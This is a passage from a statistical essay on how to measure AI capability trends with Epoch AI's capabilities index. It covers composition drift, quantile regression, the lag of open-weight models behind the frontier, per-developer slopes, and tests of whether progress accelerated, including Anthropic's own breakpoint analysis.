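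The extra 0.4 points are an estimate of the bias. Subtracting them from the measured 151 gives 150.6, which removes less than half of the error. If the models had instead scored 152 and 148, the measured frontier would be 2 points too high, but the bootstrap average would be 152.1 and the correction only 0.1. The correction is smallest when a lucky score is far above the others, and then only new test results can show that it was luck.

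## Fitting a trend to all released models

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 has scores for 230 models released since February 2023. A least-squares line through all of them rises 17.9 points a year. The highest score to date rose more slowly, by 36.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 11.2 a year. A line through the 18 record scores in that period rises 13.6 a year.

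An average can rise faster than a maximum only until it catches up. If both lines continued, the average new model would overtake the best model in existence around September 2027, which is impossible, so the slope of 17.9 is useless for extrapolation. It also poorly measures how fast a typical model improved, because the kinds of model in the table changed over time.

### Two slopes that change places

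The median is easier to interpret than the average here because a few very weak models pull the average down. For instance, Stability AI's StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B scored 54. In the following table, "20B or less" counts models whose names include a size of at most 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

| Released | Models scored | 20B or less | Median score | Record at end of period | Median's distance below record |
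|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 23 | 13 | 98.2 | 126.2 | 28.0 |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 27 | 13 | 107.4 | 126.2 | 18.8 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 31 | 14 | 119.8 | 130.0 | 10.2 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 31 | 6 | 127.5 | 142.7 | 15.2 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 33 | 0 | 139.6 | 147.5 | 7.9 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 27 | 1 | 145.0 | 155.1 | 10.1 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 41 | 0 | 149.4 | 162.5 | 13.1 |
| Jul–Aug 2026 | 17 | 0 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 |

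From 2023 to 2026, the median score rose faster than the record. The 50 models released in 2023 have a median score of 104.4 and a median release date in mid-July. The 58 models released from January to August 2026 have a median score of 152.1 and a median release date in late April. The median therefore rose by 17.1 points a year. Between the same two dates, the record rose from 126.2 (GPT-4) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or 12.7 points a year.

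Over the last full year in the table, the record instead rose more than the median, by 13.9 points compared with 9.7. These figures compare models released in the first halves of 2025 and 2026, two groups whose median release dates are exactly a year apart, on 14 April.

Someone could use the long comparison to report that ordinary models are gaining on the frontier, or the short one to report that they are falling behind, even though both comparisons use the same table and statistic.

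### Composition drift

Composition drift, a change in the kinds of models released or scored, can move an average even if no kind of model improves. Of the 50 models from 2023, 26 have names that state a size of 20 billion parameters or less, compared with none of the 58 models from 2026. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data has labels for 18 of those 26 models, all of them open-weight.

Removing the 26 small models raises the 2023 median from 104.4 to 113.3 and doesn't change the 2026 median. The median then rises 14.0 points a year instead of 17.1. The small models therefore account for about 3 points of the 4.4-point gap between the median's yearly rise and the record's.

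This correction is rough because it misses some small models. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 stay in the data because their names don't give a size. Some of the cheaper 2026 models may also be small, but companies such as OpenAI don't publish the sizes of most of their models.

The remaining difference of about 1.3 points a year probably reflects real catching up by other developers. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead in 2023, and the record hardly moved for a year while they closed the gap.

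Between 2025 and 2026, drift had the opposite effect. Small models had already disappeared from the table, but the mix of developers changed. Chinese companies made 5 of the 33 models from the first half of 2025 and 18 of the 41 from the first half of 2026. The share from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models tend to score higher, fell from 64% to 44%.

| Developer | Models, first half of 2025 | Median | Models, first half of 2026 | Median | Rise |
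|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 21 | 141.5 | 18 | 155.4 | 13.9 |
| All others | 12 | 136.2 | 23 | 148.3 | 12.1 |
| All developers | 33 | 139.6 | 41 | 149.4 | 9.7 |

The combined median rose by 9.7 points, less than the median of either group of developers did, because the weaker group grew from about a third of the table to more than half. Statisticians call this kind of result Simpson's paradox.

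For averages, an analyst can calculate the size of the drift exactly. Let w be a group's share of the models and μ its average score, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. Then

change in average = Σ w_0 · (μ_1 − μ_0) + Σ (w_1 − w_0) · μ_1

The first sum is the improvement within the groups at the old mix, and the second is the effect of the changing mix. The average for the three large companies rose from 140.3 to 153.7, and the average for the others rose from 136.1 to 148.2. At the 2025 mix, these gains would have raised the overall average by 12.9 points. The change in mix lowered it by 1.1 points, so the observed rise was 11.8 points.

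The slope depends on how the models are grouped. Grouping them by developer doesn't correct for a company releasing more small models than before, and grouping them by size misses the growing share of Chinese models. Analysts should choose the groups before looking at the slopes, because they can usually find a split that moves the slope in the direction they prefer.

### Released, or only scored?

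Small models may have disappeared from the table because developers stopped making them or because the index stopped scoring them. The table doesn't show which, because it omits unscored models.

Google's Gemma family suggests a change in which models were scored. The table includes the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 but only the 27B version of Gemma 3. Google was still releasing small models in 2025, including Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B and 12B.

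The index's minimum of four benchmark results makes such a change likely. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. The last group includes HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, older tests of common-sense reasoning that developers of small open models often reported. In 2023 a small model could qualify on its developer's reported results alone, but one from 2026 is more likely to need results from outside testers, who, like Epoch AI itself, tend to concentrate on leading models.

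Requiring four results also excludes many models. Starting from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, Zhu estimated capability scores for 782 models, with an average of fewer than five results each. Zhu's count isn't strictly comparable to Epoch's, because Epoch merges a model's different thinking settings into one entry. Even so, a trend fitted to "all released models" in Epoch's table covers a minority of the models that somebody has tested.

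Coverage of old models can also change. The index added twelve of its 50 models from 2023 after the December 2025 edition, and eight of the twelve were small. The additions had little effect on the 2023 median, which would be 105.1 without them instead of 104.4. Three 2025 models in the December edition, including DeepSeek-V3.1, are absent from the September table.

The safest description of the 17.1 points a year is therefore "the rise in the median scored release". An analyst would need a list of releases from another source, and an estimate of how the unscored ones would have scored, to claim that the median *released* model improved this fast.

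### Comparing like with like

The most direct remedy is to fit the trend within a fixed class of models. Eleven models in the table have names that include a size between 27 and 35 billion parameters, from LLaMA-33B in February 2023 to Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in April 2026. A line fitted to them rises 14.3 points a year, or 13.4 without the two coding models. Both rates are well below the 17.9 points a year for the whole table and close to the rate for the records over the same period.

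Eleven models is a small sample, and they differ even though they are similar in size. The "A3B" in the Qwen name means that the model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than LLaMA-33B was. Grouping models by price or training computation avoids this problem. Grouping by price requires the price histories discussed earlier, while Epoch AI's table of how long models led the index has a column for training computation.

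Regression can use more of the data than a single class does. Instead of one intercept for every model, the analyst gives each developer its own:

y = a_d + b · t + e

Here a_d is the usual level of developer d, and b is the slope that all developers share. The slope now depends only on differences between models from the same developer, so a new company with weak models no longer pulls it down. The drawback is that a developer with only one model, such as Databricks or Salesforce, has no effect on the slope.

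Developer effects can't correct for a company's move from one kind of model to another. Alibaba's models in the table for September 2023 are Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, and most of its 2026 entries are large models sold under names such as Plus and Max. With a single intercept for Alibaba, that move would look like progress. Giving each product family its own intercept is better. Within Gemma, for example, the largest version went from 122.4 in June 2024 to 142.4 in April 2026, a rise of 11.3 points a year. But families are short-lived, which limits how much we can learn from them about a trend over several years.

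Zhu tested this kind of correction on the price of AI services at constant quality. Adding a separate level for each provider changed the estimated yearly fall in price from 39% to 45%, so a shift towards cheap providers did not produce the fall. Fitting the model with and without group effects is a good check for a capability trend too. If the slope barely changes, the mix of those groups probably isn't causing the trend.

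Weighting models by use addresses drift as well as the question of what a typical user has, and the weights can make a large difference. For 56 models whose usage shares Zhu could recover for 2025, weighting by use raised the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices from 86% to 95% a year. That check covered only one marketplace and one year. Nobody has comparable shares back to 2023, so the 17.9-point slope can't yet be weighted by use.

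### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression estimates how the average changes over time, while quantile regression does the same for a chosen percentile. Raising the percentile in steps moves the estimated trend from the typical model to the frontier.

If τ is the chosen quantile (0.5 for the median, 0.95 for the 95th percentile) and u is a model's score minus the height of the line on its release date, the loss for that model is

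ρ_τ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0

The fitted line minimizes the sum of these losses. For the median, a model 10 points above or below the line adds 5 to the total. For the 95th percentile, a model 10 points above the line adds 9.5, and one 10 points below adds 0.5.

Raising the line by a small amount reduces this loss by 0.95 times that amount for each model above the line and increases it by 0.05 times that amount for each model below. The total loss is lowest when these changes cancel out, which happens when about 5% of the models are above the line and 95% are below.

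With only two dates, the line for each quantile joins that quantile's values in the two groups, so the calculation needs no special software. The next table treats all the 2023 models as released in mid-July and all the 2026 models as released in late April. The last column uses the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Percentile | 2023 | Jan–Aug 2026 | Points per year, 2023 to 2026 | Points per year, 2025 to 2026 |
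|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.8 | 144.2 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| 25th | 93.9 | 147.8 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| 50th | 104.4 | 152.1 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 75th | 113.0 | 156.2 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| 90th | 118.2 | 158.7 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| 95th | 121.1 | 161.6 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Highest | 126.2 | 162.5 | 13.0 | 15.0 |

From 2023 to 2026, scores rose faster among weaker models, by nearly 20 points a year for the weakest and 13 for the strongest. The lower half of the distribution moved closer to the top, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank from 29 points to 15. A single slope of 17.9 points a year does not show this narrowing.

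The last year has no such pattern. The best model gained most, the median gained least, and the 10th percentile gained more than the 95th. With 33 models in one group and 41 in the other, replacing two or three models could change the order, so the differences between neighbouring rows aren't reliable.

Composition drift still affects quantile regression, but much less at high quantiles. Removing the 26 small models from the 2023 group raises its median by nearly 9 points and its 95th percentile by less than one point. The slope at the median drops from 17.1 to 14.0 points a year, while the slope at the 95th percentile drops only from 14.5 to 14.3.

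The 95th percentile describes the stronger models released at a given time, not the frontier, and unlike a record, it can fall. Raising τ towards 1 doesn't produce the usual frontier trend either, because at the limit the quantile line lies on or above every model in the table, while the usual trend passes through the middle of the records. High quantiles also depend on very little data. In a group of 41 models, the 95th percentile is the score of the third-best model.

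Many of the models in the table are also closely related, such as the six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, so they aren't independent evidence about progress. To get an interval for a population slope or a quantile slope, an analyst should resample whole families and refit the line each time. Resampling single models would make the interval too narrow.

### The least precise scores

A population fit has to include all released models, not just the frontier models that testers examine most. On Zhu's capability scale, the median standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth. By release year, it falls from 0.197 for 2024 models to 0.097 for 2026 models.

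Zhu had expected the opposite, because the best models get nearly full marks on many tests. But the number of results matters more, and laboratories and leaderboards test the leading models on more benchmarks. Differences in capability and similar factors explain about 13% of the variation in the standard errors, and adding the number of benchmark results per model raises this to 69%.

Epoch AI's table shows the same imbalance. The median width of the 90% intervals is 16.2 points for models from 2023 and 4.3 for models from 2026. Some of the extra width reflects distance from the two models whose scores Epoch fixes, but small models with few results have the widest intervals. StableLM's runs from 33 to 72.

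Random error of this kind doesn't bias a least-squares slope if it averages zero at every date. But it makes the slope less certain, and the least reliable scores are at the early end of the period, where each model has the most influence. Removing StableLM alone lowers the slope from 17.9 for all 230 models to 17.6. Median regression is much less sensitive, since a model far below the line has the same effect whether it scored 54 or 74. Estimates of the lower quantiles are less reliable because noise widens the measured spread. The 10th percentile for 2023 is probably somewhat too low, and its rise since then somewhat too steep.

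Errors that many weak models share are more serious. Thirty-eight of the 2023 models appear in both the December and September editions, and refitting the index raised their median score from 103.1 to 105.1. The weakest models' scores changed most, with DeepSeek Coder 1.3B gaining 11 points and Cerebras-GPT-13B gaining 9, while GPT-4 gained 0.4. A two-point rise at the start of the period lowers the population slope by about 0.7 points a year but barely changes the frontier slope.

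Comparing how two versions of a scale rank the models won't reveal this problem, because slopes depend on the distances between models, which can change even when the order doesn't. Zhu refitted the capability scale without six benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated price of an extra unit of capability fell by about half under one method.

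Weighting each model by its precision to account for uneven errors would change what a fit to all released models describes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 would count about 22 times as much as StableLM. Since well-tested models are mostly strong ones, the weighted line would describe something closer to the frontier than to the typical release.

Zhu's alternative, regression calibration, uses the same shrinkage formula as Smith and Winkler. Its target is the average for models that went on sale in the same month. If the formula were applied to Epoch's scores with the 2023 average of 102.8 as the target, StableLM's score would rise from 54 to about 77. The least certain scores are mostly low, so shrinkage would also raise the early end of the trend and reduce the slope. Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. The average for models of similar size would be a better target, because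 an average that includes GPT-4 and Claude 2 is a poor guess for a 7-billion-parameter model.

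## Trends for open-weight models and for single developers

Composition drift is a smaller problem when a narrow, fixed rule determines which models are included. For example, a trend can track only the best model that anyone can download, or only the best model from one company. Comparing these trends with the frontier's shows how far behind open-weight models are and whether the frontier sped up because one developer did.

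### Building the open-weight series

To build an open-weight series, the analyst removes every model whose weights aren't public and then extracts the records as before. The analyst needs to check the access labels because they change between editions. Epoch AI's December 2025 data lists access to DeepSeek-V3.2 as unknown, while its May 2026 table marks it as open. The May table has no label for Z.ai's GLM-5.1, so the figures below leave that model out.

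Epoch's labels also divide open weights into those that anyone may use, those with restricted licences and those with non-commercial licences. The licence matters to a company that wants to build a product, but it doesn't affect when a capability can no longer be withdrawn, so a series for predicting that date should include all three kinds.

The release date needs checking too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 157.33 and a date of 16 July 2026. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, still showed a countdown to the release of the weights on 27 July. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company published them that day. Kimi K3 is therefore an open-weight model, but it should enter the series 11 days after Epoch AI's date. Few people can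 run it themselves because its files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

### Measuring the lag

Lag can be read from the chart in two directions. If an open-weight model with score S comes out on date D, then

horizontal lag = D − T(S)

vertical gap = F(D) − S

Here T(S) is the date the frontier first reached score S, and F(D) is the frontier's score on date D. The horizontal lag is measured in time and the vertical gap in points.

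The frontier first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55. The ordinary GPT-5.4, released the same day, fell just short at 156.49. The lag from 5 March is 133 days (4.4 months) to the table's date of 16 July, or 144 days (4.7 months) to the release of the weights. On that day the record was Claude Fable 5's 162.48, so the vertical gap was 5.2 points.

The lag also depends on which closed models are included. Without OpenAI's "pro" models, the first match is GPT-5.5 in April, and the lag drops to 3.1 months. Measurement error has an even larger effect. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, and the two ends give lags of 7.5 and 3.1 months if the frontier's scores are treated as exact.

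The next table applies the same rule to eight open-weight records.

| Open-weight record | Weights released | ECI | First closed model to reach that score | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 128.97 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.72 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 144.77 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
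| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.11 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 | 5.2 |

These lags are shorter than typical because each is measured on the day a new open-weight record appeared. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next record. On 26 July 2026, the best downloadable model was still GLM-5.2, whose score the frontier had passed 8.2 months earlier. A day later, a new record cut the lag to 4.7 months. Averaging over days instead of releases would give a more typical lag.

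A single model's estimated lag also depends on the measure. For GLM-5.2, the estimates range from about 3 to 7 months, before accounting for statistical uncertainty. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same horizontal rule to another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 is 6.9 months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested it on cyberattack tasks and found a lag of 4 months on narrow tasks and 7 months on longer ones.

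A model can also lag further behind the frontier in cyber skills than in its general score. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British government test found Kimi K3's cyber abilities far behind those of frontier models, although its scores on popular benchmarks were close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 lags by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. The cyber lag is more relevant than the general lag for forecasting when strong hacking tools will be free to download.

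### Epoch's estimates

Epoch AI first estimated the average lag between closed and open-weight models in October 2025, using models released since January 2023. It plotted the two series as step curves and averaged the horizontal distance between them over the range of scores that both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3), which the headline rounds to 3. The average gap in scores at a given time was 7 points (interval: 0 to 14).

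An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed model if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for example, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months despite scoring a point less. If no shortfall is allowed, the first model to catch up was Llama 3.1-405B, after 16 months.

Epoch AI's second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works day by day:

1. Find the best open-weight model available on that day.
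2. Compare it with each past record holder in resampled versions of the index, using the same resample for both models.
3. Count it as level with a record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.
4. Find the last date on which the frontier was still at a level the open-weight model had matched, and count the days since.

The average lag was four months, and the average vertical gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If the open-weight model's own score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months.

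The stricter figure fits better with the 8-point gap, since the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points at 14 points a year. The four-month figure is shorter because it resolves uncertainty in the scores in the open-weight model's favor, which makes a larger difference when scores are noisier. For the same dates, the strict rule gives about 7 months and 9.4 points with the September scores, partly because GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 2.4 points higher than it was in May.

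The rise in the estimated lag from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because 4 months is well inside the first estimate's interval. The two studies also averaged over different things, one over scores and the other over days. Epoch suspects that its estimate is too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

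### Equal slopes and a constant lag

Open-weight models can improve as fast as the frontier and never catch up. Suppose the frontier follows a + b·t and the open-weight series repeats it L years later:

O(t) = a + b·(t − L) = F(t) − b·L

If the open-weight and frontier trend lines have the same slope of b points per year, the lag of L years between them stays constant, and so does the vertical gap of b·L points. With b = 14 and a lag of six months, the gap is 7 points. A steep open-weight slope is therefore a sign of catching up only if it is steeper than the frontier's.

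If the open-weight slope is b_o instead, the lag changes each year by

1 − b_o / b

If open-weight models improved by 16 points a year and the frontier by 14, the lag would shrink by a seventh of a year, or 1.7 months, every year. The lag in time and the gap in points can also move in different directions when the frontier changes pace. If the frontier speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year and open-weight models stay six months behind, the gap eventually grows from 3 points to 7 while the lag remains six months.

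In the September data, whether open-weight models are falling further behind the frontier depends on where the trend line starts. A line through the open-weight records from Qwen2.5-72B, released a week after o1-mini, to Kimi K3 rises 13.4 points a year. That is close to the frontier's 14.2 and implies a nearly constant lag. Starting four months later with DeepSeek-R1 lowers the slope to 10.4, which would lengthen the lag by about three months a year. DeepSeek-R1 came unusually close to the frontier record, so this second line starts when the lag was short.

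The slope also depends on where the series ends. Without Kimi K3, the line starting at DeepSeek-R1 rises only 8.9 points a year. The longer series is a better guide to the general pace because no single model changes its slope as much, but neither line rules out a lag that grows or shrinks by a month or two a year.

### Developer lines

A quick way to estimate a company's pace is to divide the gain between two of its models by the time between them. From o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI gained 19.0 points in 492 days, or 14.1 points a year. Anthropic gained 16.1 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, and Google gained 9.1 a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

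These figures look like a ranking, but they depend heavily on which two models the analyst picks.

| Developer | First model | Last model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.6 |
| OpenAI | o1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.1 |
| OpenAI | o1 | GPT-5.5 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |
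| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 14.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 12.3 |

Anthropic's rate rose from 12.7 to 16.1 in the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then fell to 14.0 with Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5. Google's rate of 9.1 is measured from a model in the larger Pro tier to one in the cheaper Flash tier. Within either tier, the rate was higher. The lower figure is still informative about Google's best available model, because the table has no Gemini Pro after February 2026.

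Fitting a line to many models makes the result less dependent on the endpoints. The next table compares the end-to-end rates with two least-squares fits for each company. One fit uses the company's successive best models, and the other uses every model it released from the same starting model to the end of the table.

| Developer | End to end | Successive best models | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|
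| OpenAI | 14.1 | 13.5 (9 models) | 13.7 (29 models) |
| Anthropic | 16.1 | 15.5 (9 models) | 15.1 (14 models) |
| Google | 9.1 | 9.7 (5 models) | 7.7 (16 models) |

The order is the same in every column, but the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is uncertain. The slopes through their best models have ordinary standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.5 points a year, so the difference of 2 points a year is only about one standard error.

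Fitting a trend to all of a developer's releases brings back composition drift on a smaller scale. Removing three small models from Google's list, Gemma 4 and two Flash-Lite versions, raises its slope from 7.7 to 11.2. OpenAI's list also contains many small models, but they are spread over the whole period, so they have little effect. The fit to all releases is therefore mainly useful as a check. Analysts should select models by name as well as by developer, because some rows of the table don't name the developer.

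### How steady developers can make the frontier speed up

The frontier's slope can change when the lead passes from one company to another. Suppose two developers improve at constant rates:

A(t) = 130 + 8t

B(t) = 124 + 12t

B starts 6 points behind A and closes the gap by 4 points a year, so it catches up after 1.5 years, when both score 142. The frontier follows A until then, rising 8 points a year, and follows B afterwards, rising 12 points a year. A line fitted to the frontier over the first 1.5 years has a slope of 8, and a line fitted over the next 1.5 years has a slope of 12. Progress appears to speed up by 50%, although neither developer's rate of improvement changed.

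This effect can only bend the frontier upwards, because the maximum of a set of straight lines never bends downwards. A developer can take the lead permanently only if its line is steeper than the leader's. If the frontier slows down over several releases, either at least one developer must have slowed too or the data must be missing a model.

Overtaking can make the frontier steeper, but only up to the slope of the fastest developer's line. That developer must have been improving at the higher rate before it took the lead, so an analyst can look for the steeper trend in its earlier data.

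### Changes of leader in the data

The first half of 2024 looks much like the example. After GPT-4, OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.0 points a year, from 126.19 in March 2023 to 129.05 in August 2024. Anthropic started well behind, with Claude 2 at 119.51 in July 2023, but gained 11.0 points a year up to Claude 3 Opus and 12.0 a year from there to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic took the lead narrowly in February 2024 and more clearly in June. The frontier therefore switched from OpenAI's nearly flat trend to Anthropic's, which had already been steep for some time.

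Epoch AI's December analysis found that frontier progress accelerated in April 2024, in the middle of this change of leader, so one developer overtaking another may explain part of the acceleration. The evidence for this is limited because Claude 2's 90% interval is about ten points wide, so Anthropic's trend line could be considerably flatter or steeper.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6 points above the company's previous best model, released five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's best score has since risen at about 14 points a year. Because a single developer's scores began rising faster, the speed-up on this index was real and not just the result of one developer overtaking another.

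Since then the lead has changed hands five times, but mostly not in the way the example describes. Two straight lines cross only once, whereas Google took the lead from OpenAI in March and November 2025 and lost it after 16 and 23 days, respectively. Such brief leads come from the timing of releases, because each company's best score rises only when it releases a better model. The company that did so most recently is often ahead for a while.

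Claude Fable 5 took the record because it scored about 3 points above Anthropic's fitted line. On the day the model came out, that line was still 2.4 points below OpenAI's. Fable 5 is nevertheless the best candidate for a case where one developer's trend overtook another's, since Anthropic's line has a steeper slope than OpenAI's.

From o1 onwards, changes of leader have had little effect on the slope. A line through the frontier records rises 13.9 points a year, and a line through OpenAI's best models alone rises 13.5, so the changes added at most about 0.4 points a year.

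The frontier trend can also hide a slowdown at a single developer. Google's best score rose 13.3 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but only 5.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The frontier kept its pace because other companies were setting the records.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own pace

Anthropic has fitted a capability slope to its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, introduces a version of Epoch's index called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

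The company wanted to know whether its progress had sped up, because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. If capabilities aren't improving faster, AI can't be the cause of an acceleration. Finding an acceleration only shows that the cause needs investigating.

Anthropic took each model's best setting and kept only the models that advanced its own frontier. It split this series at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and fitted one line to each part. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

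Such a wide range is to be expected when the breakpoint is near the end of a short series. The public table doesn't include Mythos Preview, but the same kind of test can be run on Anthropic's successive best models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5. This version fits separate least-squares lines before and after the breakpoint, with the breakpoint model included in both.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
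|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.8 | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.0 | 144.6 | 10.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same each time. The later slope depends on very few models, and in the last row it comes from two models released 12 days apart, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that Anthropic's progress became ten times as fast. The new model's distance above the old trend is more informative. Fable 5 is 4.5 points above a line through the eight earlier models, or about four months ahead of it.

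Anthropic tested its result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a bend in the trend at the time. The size of the bend varied considerably between these tests. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has a wide error bar. Anthropic does not claim that the faster pace will continue.

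The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some reason to doubt that the faster pace had lasted. When Anthropic released it, the company reported that a line through eight of its models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because the fit uses only models that set a new high for the company and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Its score isn't decisive evidence of a slowdown, since a company can develop a smaller or cheaper model alongside its strongest one, but a chart of one developer's trend should show such models even if the fit leaves them out.

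Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. Its main evidence is a set of interviews in which staff traced the gains to human research done without significant help from AI. It also surveyed technical staff, who reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power. Neither claim can be tested with the slope. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the research details are sensitive.

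## Testing a claim of acceleration on several model sets

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The trend used 17 of the 149 models in the data, though many readers would take the result as a claim about AI in general. One way to test the claim is to keep the scores and dates and change only which models are included.

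### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI took the records from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet on a break date T:

y = a + b_1 · min(t − T, 0) + b_2 · max(t − T, 0)

Epoch tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope before that date, b_1, was 8.3 points a year, and the slope after it, b_2, was 15.5. The ratio b_2/b_1 is 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

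The 90% interval for the break date is wide, running from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-mini, so the date alone isn't evidence that reasoning models caused the break. However, the fitted lines before and after the break have to meet. If scores jump when a new kind of model arrives, the fit can match the jump only by placing the break earlier or making the second line steeper. The eight reasoning records in the same edition, fitted alone, rise 13.5 points a year rather than 15.5.

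Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the two fits using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalize extra parameters. A lower score is better.

| Fit | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC values imply that fitting two lines instead of one cuts the sum of squared residuals by about 42%. Epoch converts the differences in AIC and BIC into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7, respectively, both in favour of two lines. In 2,000 resamples of the 17 records, two lines had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

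This is moderately good evidence of a bend in the frontier series. It is probably weaker than it looks from the ratios, because the penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter even though searching over thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise. The comparison also left out smooth curves, which Epoch tested later.

Anyone can rebuild the 17 records from Epoch's published table and change the list. The next table keeps the break at 8 April 2024 throughout.

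| Records in the fit | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, from December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| All 17, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0 | 15.9 | 2.0 |
| 13, from GPT-4 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| 14, from LLaMA-65B | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |

The slope after the break hardly changes between model sets, but the slope before it depends on a few old models. Starting the list at GPT-4 gives a sixfold speed-up. Starting it at LLaMA-65B, which counts as a record only because it comes first, gives a 1.5-fold speed-up. Epoch found that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That holds for the direction of the change in slope but not for its size.

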